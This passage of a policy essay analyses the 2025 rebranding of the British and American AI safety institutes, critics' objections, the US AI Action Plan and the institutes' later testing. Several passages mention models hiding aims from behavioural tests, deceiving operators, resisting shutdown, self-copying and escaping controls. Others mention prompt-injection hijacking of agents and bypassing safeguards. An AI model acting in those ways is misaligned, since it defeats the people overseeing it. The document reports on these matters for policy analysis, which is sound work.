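People who work on security make the same point. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warned that AI systems can misbehave badly "even under non-adversarial conditions", when nobody is attacking them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that safety work focus on unintended harm, so an institute that exchanged safety for security in that sense would stop working on accidents entirely. British officials never adopted that definition, so the institute's name alone does not prove that it abandoned this work.

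Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that bodies without a safety institute, such as the G7, had also lost interest in safety. In 2023 the G7 governments produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test, among other things, whether models could copy themselves. Their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". In it, the governments worry mainly about the strain on electricity grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology.

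The best reply is that the British and American governments kept working on the catastrophic risks that seem nearest. A model could help someone make a pathogen that kills many people, even if the model never escapes human control, and both institutes still had the job of testing for that. The work may also be safer politically under a new name. Kraus reports that in April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. A programme that senators see that way can lose its budget, which would end its testing. The retreat also began before Trump's second term. In late 2023 France opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, about eighteen months after it had proposed them. By then it had a promising AI company of its own, Mistral.

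This defends what the governments kept, but the Center for AI Policy was complaining about what they dropped. There is also a technical reason to doubt that good work on misuse will carry over to loss of control. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a test of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, because the model displays it, but cannot show that it has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals its aim during the test leaves the same record as one that never had it. Checking for hidden aims requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely get. Testers could therefore get better at finding dangerous knowledge while learning little about hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu count the changes at both institutes among several signs of retreat, though they concede that each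 had its own cause and that outside testing of behaviour grew over the same period.

### Harm that people already suffer

The Ada Lovelace Institute had a different objection. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, its associate director Michael Birtwistle said it was unclear whether ministers still planned to deal with harms they had previously committed to tackling. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him linking the change to Britain's refusal to sign in Paris. He also addressed people who care mainly about growth, pointing to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK and warning that inaction could turn the public against AI. Kyle himself had said that businesses would use only technology they could trust.

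Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact said that if the government stopped looking at the data companies use to train their models, it risked leaving decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Kyle's answer was that other programmes and regulators deal with bias. Birtwistle's examples give that answer some support. The Dutch scandal he mentioned was presumably the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because a risk-scoring system treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Testing frontier models would not have caught the problem, but the officials who ran the system or a data protection regulator could have. Kyle's answer is weaker when many agencies build systems on the same general-purpose model.

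Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes the most systematic case that the government shut civil society out. Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, from strong to failing, against six standards from political theory. Rost judged the British institute "strained" on non-domination, the standard that affected people can effectively contest decisions about them. One reason was that the change from safety to security "removed civil society concerns from scope".

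The rating is weaker evidence than it looks. Rost acknowledges that it is one person's judgement, and four of the six arrangements received the same rating, including the EU's AI Act, which does address discrimination. The British institute never had power over anyone's use of AI, so even in 2024 it could not have provided a remedy to someone a model had treated unfairly. Campaigners did lose a public body that had early access to the models and a reason to study bias in them, but that is a smaller loss than exclusion from decisions they had once shared.

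### AI as a matter of survival

Other critics object to treating AI as a security matter at all. Securitisation theory, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s, explains why. In their account, an issue is securitised when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts the claim. Measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules, then seem justified. The theory concerns how persuasive the claim is and leaves open whether the threat is real.

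Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list the elements of the process. The two governments fit them differently:

| Element | Trump administration | British government |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | Trump, Vance and the officials behind the AI Action Plan | Kyle |
| What needs protection | The nation and its lead in AI | Citizens, institutions and the democratic way of life |
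| The threat | A rival, chiefly China, wins the race | Criminals and hostile states use AI |
| The audience | Congress, companies and allies | Parliament, companies and the public |
| Exceptional measures | Fewer rules for developers; Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts | None in February 2025; new teams and partnerships within ordinary powers |

Britain fits the theory badly, because Kyle used strong words but asked for nothing out of the ordinary. The American case fits better but is odd, because leaders who invoke national survival usually want the state to do more, while Trump's officials wanted it to demand less of companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers an explanation, arguing that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, regulatory choices with several reasonable answers become "binary questions of national survival", and almost any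 rule seems to help the enemy. Companies readily adopted the argument. In its submission on the action plan, Amazon told the government that "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security.

In the Anthropic dispute, the appeals court gave the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt where the law was unclear. This illustrates the other half of the theory, that a security label changes what the authorities may do. The dispute also confirms the fear that a military customer will press a laboratory to drop its own limits.

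Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer officials to talk about risks rather than threats. They associate threat language with a named adversary, urgency and secrecy, and risk language with finding the causes of harm, taking precautions and keeping safety margins. They analysed 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and found that Biden's order mostly used risk language. They submitted the article in November 2024, so it is not much of a guide to Trump's second term, but it shows that security language was already common. They marked militarisation 575 times in the texts and regulation 457 times. The sample included a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner about staying ahead of China, which may account for some of the difference.

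Secrecy is probably the most lasting harm. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme. The paper also predicts that people will resist talk of threats least when they have no direct experience to compare it with. Someone whose job application was rejected by screening software can dispute an official's account of such software, but hardly anyone can dispute a classified finding about nerve agents.

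A security emphasis can still produce strict rules. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the EU and China, and finds that Chinese officials, who treat AI threats as threats to social stability, respond with comprehensive state regulation. Securitisation theory explains how AI reached the top of the agenda, but it does little to explain how institutions then respond. The weak American rules came from combining security with a race against a rival, so this criticism applies better to the race than to the security emphasis.

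### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) take the objection to defence work furthest, arguing in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers are eroding the safety standards that protect soldiers and civilians. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry.

They start with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do from society's job of deciding, through its representatives, how much of that risk to tolerate. That decision sets a threshold above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the accepted risks of everyday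 life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower.

Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular equipment. One method is the safety integrity level, which grades a protective system by how often it fails when needed. At the lowest level it may fail in 1% to 10% of cases, and at the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. A shut-off valve that fails once in 1,000 demands cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000, so an engineer who knows the risk without the valve and the tolerable risk can calculate how reliable the valve has to be.

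Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies building AI have made the corresponding decision themselves because nobody else has. The companies justify their tolerance of risk by pointing to a race with China and to existential dangers that Khlaaf and Myers West call speculative. They therefore mainly criticise AI laboratories and "AI safety" organisations, and ministers much less.

The authors say developers practise "safety revisionism" by keeping a trusted term and changing its meaning. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. In the laboratories' policies the authors find vaguer claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", with no probability attached and no definition of catastrophe. They see the same fault in general evaluations. Aviation regulators certify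 a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's high scores on puzzles give a commander little evidence of whether it can identify targets. The authors also respond to Vance, who in Paris had contrasted hand-wringing about safety with building "reliable power plants", by arguing that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable.

Most of the critics' evidence is military. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to judge generative AI for defence. The task force relied on capability evaluations. A unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it, although the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications for targeting, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.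 The army also estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, using an algorithm that did not account for children without phones.

These cases are good evidence that armed forces use AI systems before testing them properly, but not that anyone lowered a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify an American programme that waived an existing standard for an AI system, and their most disturbing example comes from a third country. They also idealise the nuclear precedent. American regulators did not publish numerical safety goals for reactors until the 1980s, about 25 years after the first commercial plant opened. By then Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Nuclear history therefore doesn't show that societies normally set thresholds before they use a technology, though AI may well need them sooner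 than reactors got them.

Their dismissal of catastrophic risks as speculative conflicts with Starr's method, since much of risk analysis involves estimating the risk of accidents too rare for statistics. Later evidence has also weakened the dismissal. According to Rost, the British institute has since reported that models can complete cyber tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience, and can copy themselves in over 60% of benchmark attempts, although copying in the real world remains unlikely.

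The engineering thresholds also suit some AI systems better than others. An army's translation tool has a defined job, so testers can count its errors and compare them with a limit. A public chatbot has no fixed job, and attackers can keep trying prompts until one defeats its safeguards, so the failures they cause are not random faults. The authors' demand is therefore most convincing for military uses and less useful for the question both institutes were asking about weapons knowledge.

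The argument needs another step to count against the 2025 policy in particular. The British institute was already writing about safety cases in August 2024, under its old name, and OpenAI announced its partnership with the defence company Anduril that December. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the trouble began while AI safety was official policy. They could fairly add that the new emphasis makes it harder to stop. Kraus quotes a 2025 NATO plan that accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" for the sake of rapid adoption. This is an official statement of greater tolerance for risk, though it concerns procurement and not deaths.

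Defenders of the security emphasis can reply that armed forces already follow safety standards and the laws of war, which are stricter than anything that applies to an ordinary chatbot. Working more closely with defence scientists might also raise AI testers' standards. The AI Now Institute (2025) partly accepted this in its statement on the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. It welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the weaknesses of frontier models in defence use, such as sensitive training data that adversaries could extract. But it wanted scrutiny that was not "piecemeal or superficial" and testers who were independent of industry. These were demanding conditions for a government that had signed an agreement with Anthropic the day before.

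### Few problems, or the wrong ones

A general answer to complaints about a narrower remit is that a small institute does better work on a few problems, although neither government argued this at length. Companies give testers early access for only a limited time before release, so each extra test leaves less time for the others. Chemists and biologists with security clearances are scarce. An institute known for a few solid findings is also harder to dismiss than one that gives opinions on many subjects. Rob Reich had thought the American institute's focus on national security helped it to survive a change of president.

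This argument is strong when applied to the tiny American institute, but Washington did not follow it, since Lutnick gave CAISI new tasks as he removed old ones. The British institute, which was several times larger, also took on more work on crime as it dropped its work on bias, so both governments changed their lists of problems more than they shortened them.

The case for a small remit also doesn't settle which problems to keep. A director who ranked hazards by severity and by how few other bodies work on them would keep biological weapons, and probably loss of control, since no existing regulator is responsible for it. Bias would rank lower because regulators already deal with some of it, but it takes few resources to study. The institute's test of career advice to richer and poorer teenagers needed no laboratory or security clearance. The case for a small remit is therefore a better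 answer to Birtwistle than to the Center for AI Policy, and even against Birtwistle it doesn't justify excluding bias completely.

### Critics against critics

No government could have satisfied all of these critics. The Center for AI Policy wanted more work on AI systems that deceive and resist shutdown, but thought it debatable whether preventing bias was worthwhile. Khlaaf and Myers West think "AI safety" organisations helped cause the problem. Unlike the others, Bhatti complained that the institute was still too preoccupied with risk.

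The critics disagree most sharply about security. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, wants more of it. Ortega works at Apollo Research, the group behind the insider-trading test, and counts loss of control as a threat to national security. He classes frontier AI as "security-critical", together with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-sciences research. Ortega proposes a law requiring developers to prepare a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier model and to report incidents to a government agency, which would then help to revise the developers' procedures.

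Ortega and the AI Now researchers use the same two industries as models but draw different lessons. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably see a "national security case" as another dilution of the safety case, unless it specified a numerical threshold and a use. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer to handle AI through ordinary policymaking wherever possible. Yet Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their own argument on damage to American national security, so they make the same kind of appeal as the officials they criticise.

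Disagreements among the critics help to explain why they had so little effect in 2025, because a minister could quote one against another. The disagreements do not make any of the complaints false, and most of the critics shared a concern with harm that has no attacker. A grid failure, a biased screening program and a mistranslated phone call in a war zone can all ruin lives without anyone intending it, and an official who looks first for an enemy will tend to miss them.

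## Which hazards did the AI Action Plan keep?

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 only partly confirms the critics' worry that harm without an attacker would be neglected. Trump's officials devoted most of it to building AI faster and selling more of it, but they also asked agencies to test whether frontier models could help with weapons, to study how those models work inside, and to prepare for AI systems that fail without being attacked. They said little about systems that escape human control, and they told federal scientists to stop referring to some of the social harms that had worried Biden's officials.

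### A plan of proposals

Trump ordered the plan in Executive Order 14179 and gave his advisers 180 days to write it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios heads, led the work and had to digest more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing. The drafters grouped their proposals under three pillars:

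- **Accelerate AI innovation** has 15 headings, from cutting regulation and supporting open models to research, retraining and military adoption.
- **Build American AI infrastructure** has eight, mostly on data centres, electricity and chip factories, with some on cyber security.
- **Lead in international AI diplomacy and security** has seven, covering exports, export controls, the testing of frontier models and biosecurity.

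The AI Action Plan has no separate pillar for hazards. About ten of its thirty headings cover them, if the theft of American models counts as a hazard.

*White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. Under each heading, the plan lists "recommended policy actions", usually naming the agency that should lead. Agencies can act on these with their existing powers and money, but companies can ignore them without breaking the law. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, likewise pointed out that the proposals were limited to what the federal government could do with its own tools.

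Trump gave legal force to parts of the plan by signing three executive orders on the same day. They dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and what the third order's title calls "woke AI" in government, but not with weapons or cyber attacks.

### Weapons, cyber attacks and DNA

The AI Action Plan said that the most powerful systems may pose "novel national security risks in the near future", through cyber attacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Vance had not discussed severe harms in Paris five months earlier. The plan's list was also longer than the one Lutnick's department had published seven weeks before, which left out nuclear weapons. The plan asked CAISI to lead tests for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so the companies still had to agree to them. It also repeated Lutnick's instruction to look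 for backdoors in foreign systems and called for federal agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers.

The plan's strictest proposal, on biology, would require every institution that receives federal research money to order custom DNA from suppliers that compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Someone who had used an AI model to design a dangerous virus might need a DNA supplier to make the parts. The plan calls for the rule to be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", where suppliers are taken at their word. It also calls for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, presumably so that someone whom one company had rejected could not go to another.

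These compulsory requirements would apply to biologists and DNA suppliers, while AI developers would face none. A good argument for this is that a check on physical materials works whichever model the attacker used, including a Chinese one that no American agency could regulate. Such a check doesn't help against cyber attacks or any other harm that needs only a computer.

### An admission about frontier models

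The AI Action Plan echoes a concern of its critics when it says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It adds that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to predict what a system will do. The plan proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology. The House Science Committee explains interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as keeping them under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries.

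The second of these is the closest the Action Plan comes to loss of control, but the plan gives a different reason for the research. It says that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake", and that better science would let the government use AI systems "to their fullest potential". It does not discuss models that deceive their operators or resist being switched off.

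A method that shows why a model picked out a target might also show that the model is hiding an aim, which Seth and Sankarapu had argued behavioural tests alone cannot do. A programme that DARPA funds to field better weapons could therefore still supply some of what the Center for AI Policy thought governments had abandoned. But the Pentagon might stop paying once systems were predictable enough for its own purposes, which may not include the most worrying cases.

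### Failures without an enemy

The plan also contains a fair amount on ordinary malfunction, though it never uses that word. It calls for an "evaluations ecosystem", in which federal scientists would improve methods for measuring the performance and reliability of AI systems and build testbeds for them in farming, transport and health care. It also suggests that regulators explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The purpose was mainly to speed up adoption. The plan attributes slow uptake in fields such as health care partly to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", which is close to Kyle's argument in Munich.

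The AI Action Plan also called for the government to be ready "if systems fail", so that critical services suffer as little as possible. Under the plan, NIST would work with industry on standards and equipment for incident response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body for civilian cyber defence, would rewrite its instructions to cover AI. These measures would cover the Center for AI Policy's example of a model that fails while running a power grid, but only after the failure.

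The AI Action Plan is less thorough about preventing such a failure. It says AI in safety-critical uses should be robust and have instruments that detect changes in its performance. But the actions it recommends there are all about sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities, and none addresses failures that happen without an attacker.

In the AI Action Plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio promised that AI would help American workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it", as Vance had predicted. But a few pages later the plan makes some provision for job losses. The Labor Department is to pay for "rapid retraining" of people who lose their jobs to AI, and government statisticians are to measure how many do.

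### What the drafters wanted removed

The best-known deletion is from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use. Congress had asked for the guide in a law passed in 2020. The AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

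CSET noticed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The plan's drafters may have been thinking of NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative AI, which does discuss it, or they may not have checked. Either way, the instruction is better evidence of which subjects the administration disliked than of what NIST had written.

NIST has been slow to revise its AI Risk Management Framework. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other business groups asked the Commerce Department, which was preparing what they called "targeted modifications", to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They wrote that the framework gave companies a "common language" and that companies had "invested heavily" in using it. Six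 months later the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. Meanwhile NIST had begun to extend the existing version. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a supplement on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure.

If NIST removes only the listed references, the framework's method for finding and managing risks will remain, and a company could still use it to check its software for discrimination. But the government would no longer be encouraging companies to do so, which is a real loss because a voluntary guide does little more than encourage.

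The demand for neutral models took effect much faster. The AI Action Plan recommended that the government buy only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump put this into an order the same day. According to the House Science Committee, agencies may buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, but a developer can meet the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about the model, such as its evaluations. In practice this resembles a rather mild disclosure rule. Such a rule is odd in a programme of deregulation, since Biden's order had also called for developers' test results, though on biological weapons.

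The AI Action Plan also asks CAISI to check Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It thus keeps bias as a hazard but changes the word's meaning from unequal treatment of people to political slant. It proposes no test for whether a model rates job applicants differently by race or sex. An agency might still run one, because the section on evaluations encourages tests for "compliance with existing law", which forbids discrimination.

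The AI Action Plan also made a less noticed proposal about the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. It called for a review of all the investigations the agency had begun under Biden, and of its past orders and settlements, to remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation". This could have a more direct effect on people already harmed by AI products than a change of wording in a voluntary guide.

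### Six hazards in five documents

The table compares the plan with the main texts that came before it. "Named" means the text refers to the harm, "implied" means its wording covers the harm without referring to it directly, and "absent" means it does not treat the subject as a danger. The British texts are the press release, Kyle's speech, his letter and his written statement.

| Hazard | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | British texts, February 2025 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
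|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Implied, as risks in biotechnology | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber attack | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Implied, as risks from the models themselves | Absent | Implied, as research on control |
| Bias | Named | Named | Named, in order to exclude it | Absent | Named, as ideological bias |
| Misinformation | Named | Named | Absent | Implied, as foreign influence | Named, as a subject to delete |
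| Jobs | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Named |

Every document covers cyber attacks and weapons. Loss of control was first named as a danger and later only implied, and Lutnick's department left it out altogether. The plan refers to it again, but only slightly. Counting words can mislead, because "bias" and "misinformation" both appear in the plan but are no longer used for the same purpose as in 2023.

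Some of these entries are matters of judgement. A reader who thinks the drafters wanted research on control only to make military systems dependable would mark loss of control as absent from the plan. Another could argue that the introduction's promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" makes loss of control more than implied. The documents also differ in kind. A plan of more than twenty pages will name more hazards than a press release, and a declaration by 28 countries leaves out whatever any one of them would not accept.

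Comparing the texts shows what officials were willing to endorse publicly. This has practical value, because a civil servant can cite the plan when seeking money for research on control, but not for research on misinformation. But the texts do not show how many people work on a subject or what the classified tests cover, and work can continue after officials stop using its name.

The hazards listed in the plan are also a poor guide to what a government will do in an emergency. The plan left developers to decide how to release their models and proposed no specific restrictions on American ones. Yet in June 2026 the administration temporarily limited foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

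### How analysts read the plan

People who worry about severe risks from frontier AI mostly liked the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the tests for national security risks first and the research on interpretability second. It also praises the preparation for incidents because it makes the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation, an argument well suited to this administration. It adds that the plan's value will depend on what agencies do with it.

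Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, called the plan "a very promising start". Two of them counted 17 mentions of CAISI, whose survival had been in doubt until Lutnick's announcement. CSET thought the warm reception was partly due to the number of ideas the drafters had taken from the public comments, including tighter security at AI laboratories and continued research on interpretability.

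IAPS staff had three complaints about how hazards were handled. Jenny Marron asked why all three executive orders issued that day promoted AI and none advanced the plan's security provisions, when agencies were losing staff and money and would have to choose what to drop. Oscar Delaney objected that the plan provided for close monitoring of foreign developers but little openness from American ones, whose unreleased models were ahead of anything abroad. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien thought that the emphasis on a race "downplays" the danger of "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control", which they described as a possible future competitor to both America and China.

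Delaney's objection is the strongest of the three because the drafters expected dangerous abilities to appear in American models first. If they were right, the models that most need outside scrutiny are those American companies have built but not yet released.

These reviewers come from three organisations that work mainly on advanced AI and national security, so they do not represent all the critics. Neither Bullock nor the IAPS staff mentioned the changes to NIST's framework, and CSET did little more than correct a factual error by the drafters. The Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about bias, made in response to Kyle's announcement, would have applied at least as well to the plan.

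### A year of carrying it out

The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence as of 27 August 2026. It found that agencies had:

- completed a public output for 7;
- partly implemented 54;
- begun work on 9;
- left no publicly verifiable trace of progress on 33.

Its reviewers found that departments had the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and a weaker one on those that needed construction, money from Congress or the agreement of companies. This kind of audit is least reliable on hazards. The agencies that test for weapons risks have good reason to keep their results secret, so a lack of public evidence may mean either that the work is secret or that nobody did it.

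Evaluation went further than the plan's other hazard provisions. By August CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary assessment, with the British institute, of the cyber abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The reviewers could not tell from the public record how agencies use such findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

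Marron's question about security orders was answered late. The reviewers say two presidential memoranda provide some of the strongest public evidence of progress on national security. One directs agencies to plan high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. The White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* also lists an order on AI innovation and security dated 2 June 2026, more than ten months after the plan. The order set up voluntary tests of cyber capability.

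On jobs, the Labor Department announced about $50 million in retraining grants and published guidance on AI skills. The reviewers thought the next thing to check was whether the grants reached any workers.

The plan was strictest on biosecurity, but that is where its record is poorest. The reviewers found no new government-wide requirement with the enforcement the plan called for, and no arrangement for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The Biden administration's 2024 screening framework still applies. It relies on suppliers to attest that they follow the rules, a practice the drafters wanted to replace. The Wilson Center acknowledges that some of the work may not be public, but a rule that binds every federally funded laboratory would be hard to keep secret.

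The review's text does not describe a DARPA programme on interpretability and control either. This may be one of the provisions that nobody outside government can check. If the programme never started, the plan's admission that AI systems are poorly understood has so far led to less than its admirers hoped.

By contrast, work on incident response has expanded beyond what the drafters asked for. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency now plans to update its main guide to handling cyber incidents. One part would cover cyber security incidents involving AI systems. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm, including cases where nobody has broken into a system.

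In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test frontier models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls or human oversight. The recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. NIST presented the practices as progress on the AI Action Plan, and loss of control returned to American policy through a recommendation about emergency planning.

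The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence" And Signals Potential Federal Legislative* notes that the order changes the term but not which technologies federal law covers. CAISI so became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it wrote the October practices under that name. In them, it asks companies to report any agent that escapes its controls, but reporting is voluntary.

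## Did the two institutes' work change?

CAISI wrote its October practices for companies, but its main job is still to test models. Since June 2026 it has told the public very little about the results, while the British institute continues to describe its tests openly. Peter Kyle had promised that the work in London "won't change", and Brad Carson had called CAISI the old mission under a new name.

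The table compares each institute before and after its renaming.

| Measure | British institute, to February 2025 | British institute, since then | American institute, to June 2025 | CAISI, since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Weapons, cyber attacks, agents, safeguards, effects on society including bias | Much the same, with crime added and bias dropped | Tests for security risks; guidance on a wider range of harms | Security risks and the strength of Chinese models |
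| Published tests of models | Some alone, some with the Americans | American and Chinese models | American models, with the British | Mainly Chinese models |
| Early access to models | If developers agree | If developers agree | OpenAI and Anthropic | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Staff | Dozens of researchers | More than three times CAISI's | About a dozen in 2024 | Less than a third of the British number |
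| Budget | An initial £100 million | About $80–90 million a year | About $10 million | About $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| Head | Oliver Ilott | An interim director from the intelligence world, from September 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | Two directors within four months of 2026, then an acting one |

### British tests after the renaming

In May 2025, three months after Kyle's speech, the British institute published a research agenda. It covered the subjects he had stressed, including cyber attacks, dangerous chemistry and biology, and crime, but also how AI systems might manipulate people and how society could withstand AI's effects. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published that December, covered people's use of chatbots for emotional support as well as weapons and hacking. Meyer's statement in February that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on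 societal risks" therefore turned out to be wrong. Bias did disappear, and the earlier test in which a model steered poorer teenagers away from diplomacy would have no obvious place in the new agenda.

AISI still studies models' cyber abilities, but its methods have changed a lot. In early 2024 it relied on expert judgement to assess whether models might help novices with a few attack tasks. It now uses two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each cover one skill, at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses, where a model has to plan a long attack and carry out every step itself. The ranges matter more for policy because a criminal who wants to rob a company has to complete the whole chain of steps.

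In 2026 the institute put Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose cyber abilities had interested the Pentagon, through these tests. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the testers varied how much computing the model could use on each attempt, up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), or roughly 75 million words read and written. The model did better with more computing and was still improving at the highest limit. The measured result is a lower limit on its abilities, and an attacker with more money could expect better results.

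The tests also favoured the model because the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and it was not penalised for setting off alerts. The institute accepted that Mythos Preview might fail against a well-defended system. It also concluded that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It advised organisations to take ordinary precautions by installing updates, controlling access, keeping logs and following Cyber Essentials, the National Cyber Security Centre's basic scheme.

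All of this fits the institute's founding paper of 2023, though the results would probably have alarmed an official at the time. The companies also appear to use the findings. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, then its newest systems, each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

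The UK institute's leadership has moved closer to the security services and to Downing Street. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. A director from GCHQ might favour the questions that agency works on. But the agenda that included manipulation predates the appointment, and none of the evidence shows that anyone has cut it since.

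### How CAISI measures Chinese models

The American institute's published work changed more. NIST's list of work from before the renaming includes a second draft of guidelines for developers, research on AI agents, and a joint test with the British institute of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. After June 2025, the models CAISI wrote about were mostly Chinese, and it compared them with American models.

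The first large example came in September 2025, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the gaps were widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. The Chinese models were far easier to hijack or talk out of their safeguards, and they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

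Two of the four headings, cost and adoption, are unrelated to hazards. They belong to the task of assessing international competition, which Lutnick had added in June. A buyer may well want to know that an American model is cheaper for the same work, but a safety institute has no particular reason to compare prices.

The security results are more useful, at least to companies that build on DeepSeek's models. A company whose customer service agent runs on DeepSeek should worry if a hidden instruction in an e-mail can take the agent over. The finding about safeguards is less informative about determined criminals, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and a skilled user can alter a downloaded model to remove its refusals anyway. The propaganda result depends on which narratives the testers chose to count. The AI Action Plan called for this test only on Chinese models, so there is no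 equivalent figure for how often an American model repeats the US government's preferred account of events.

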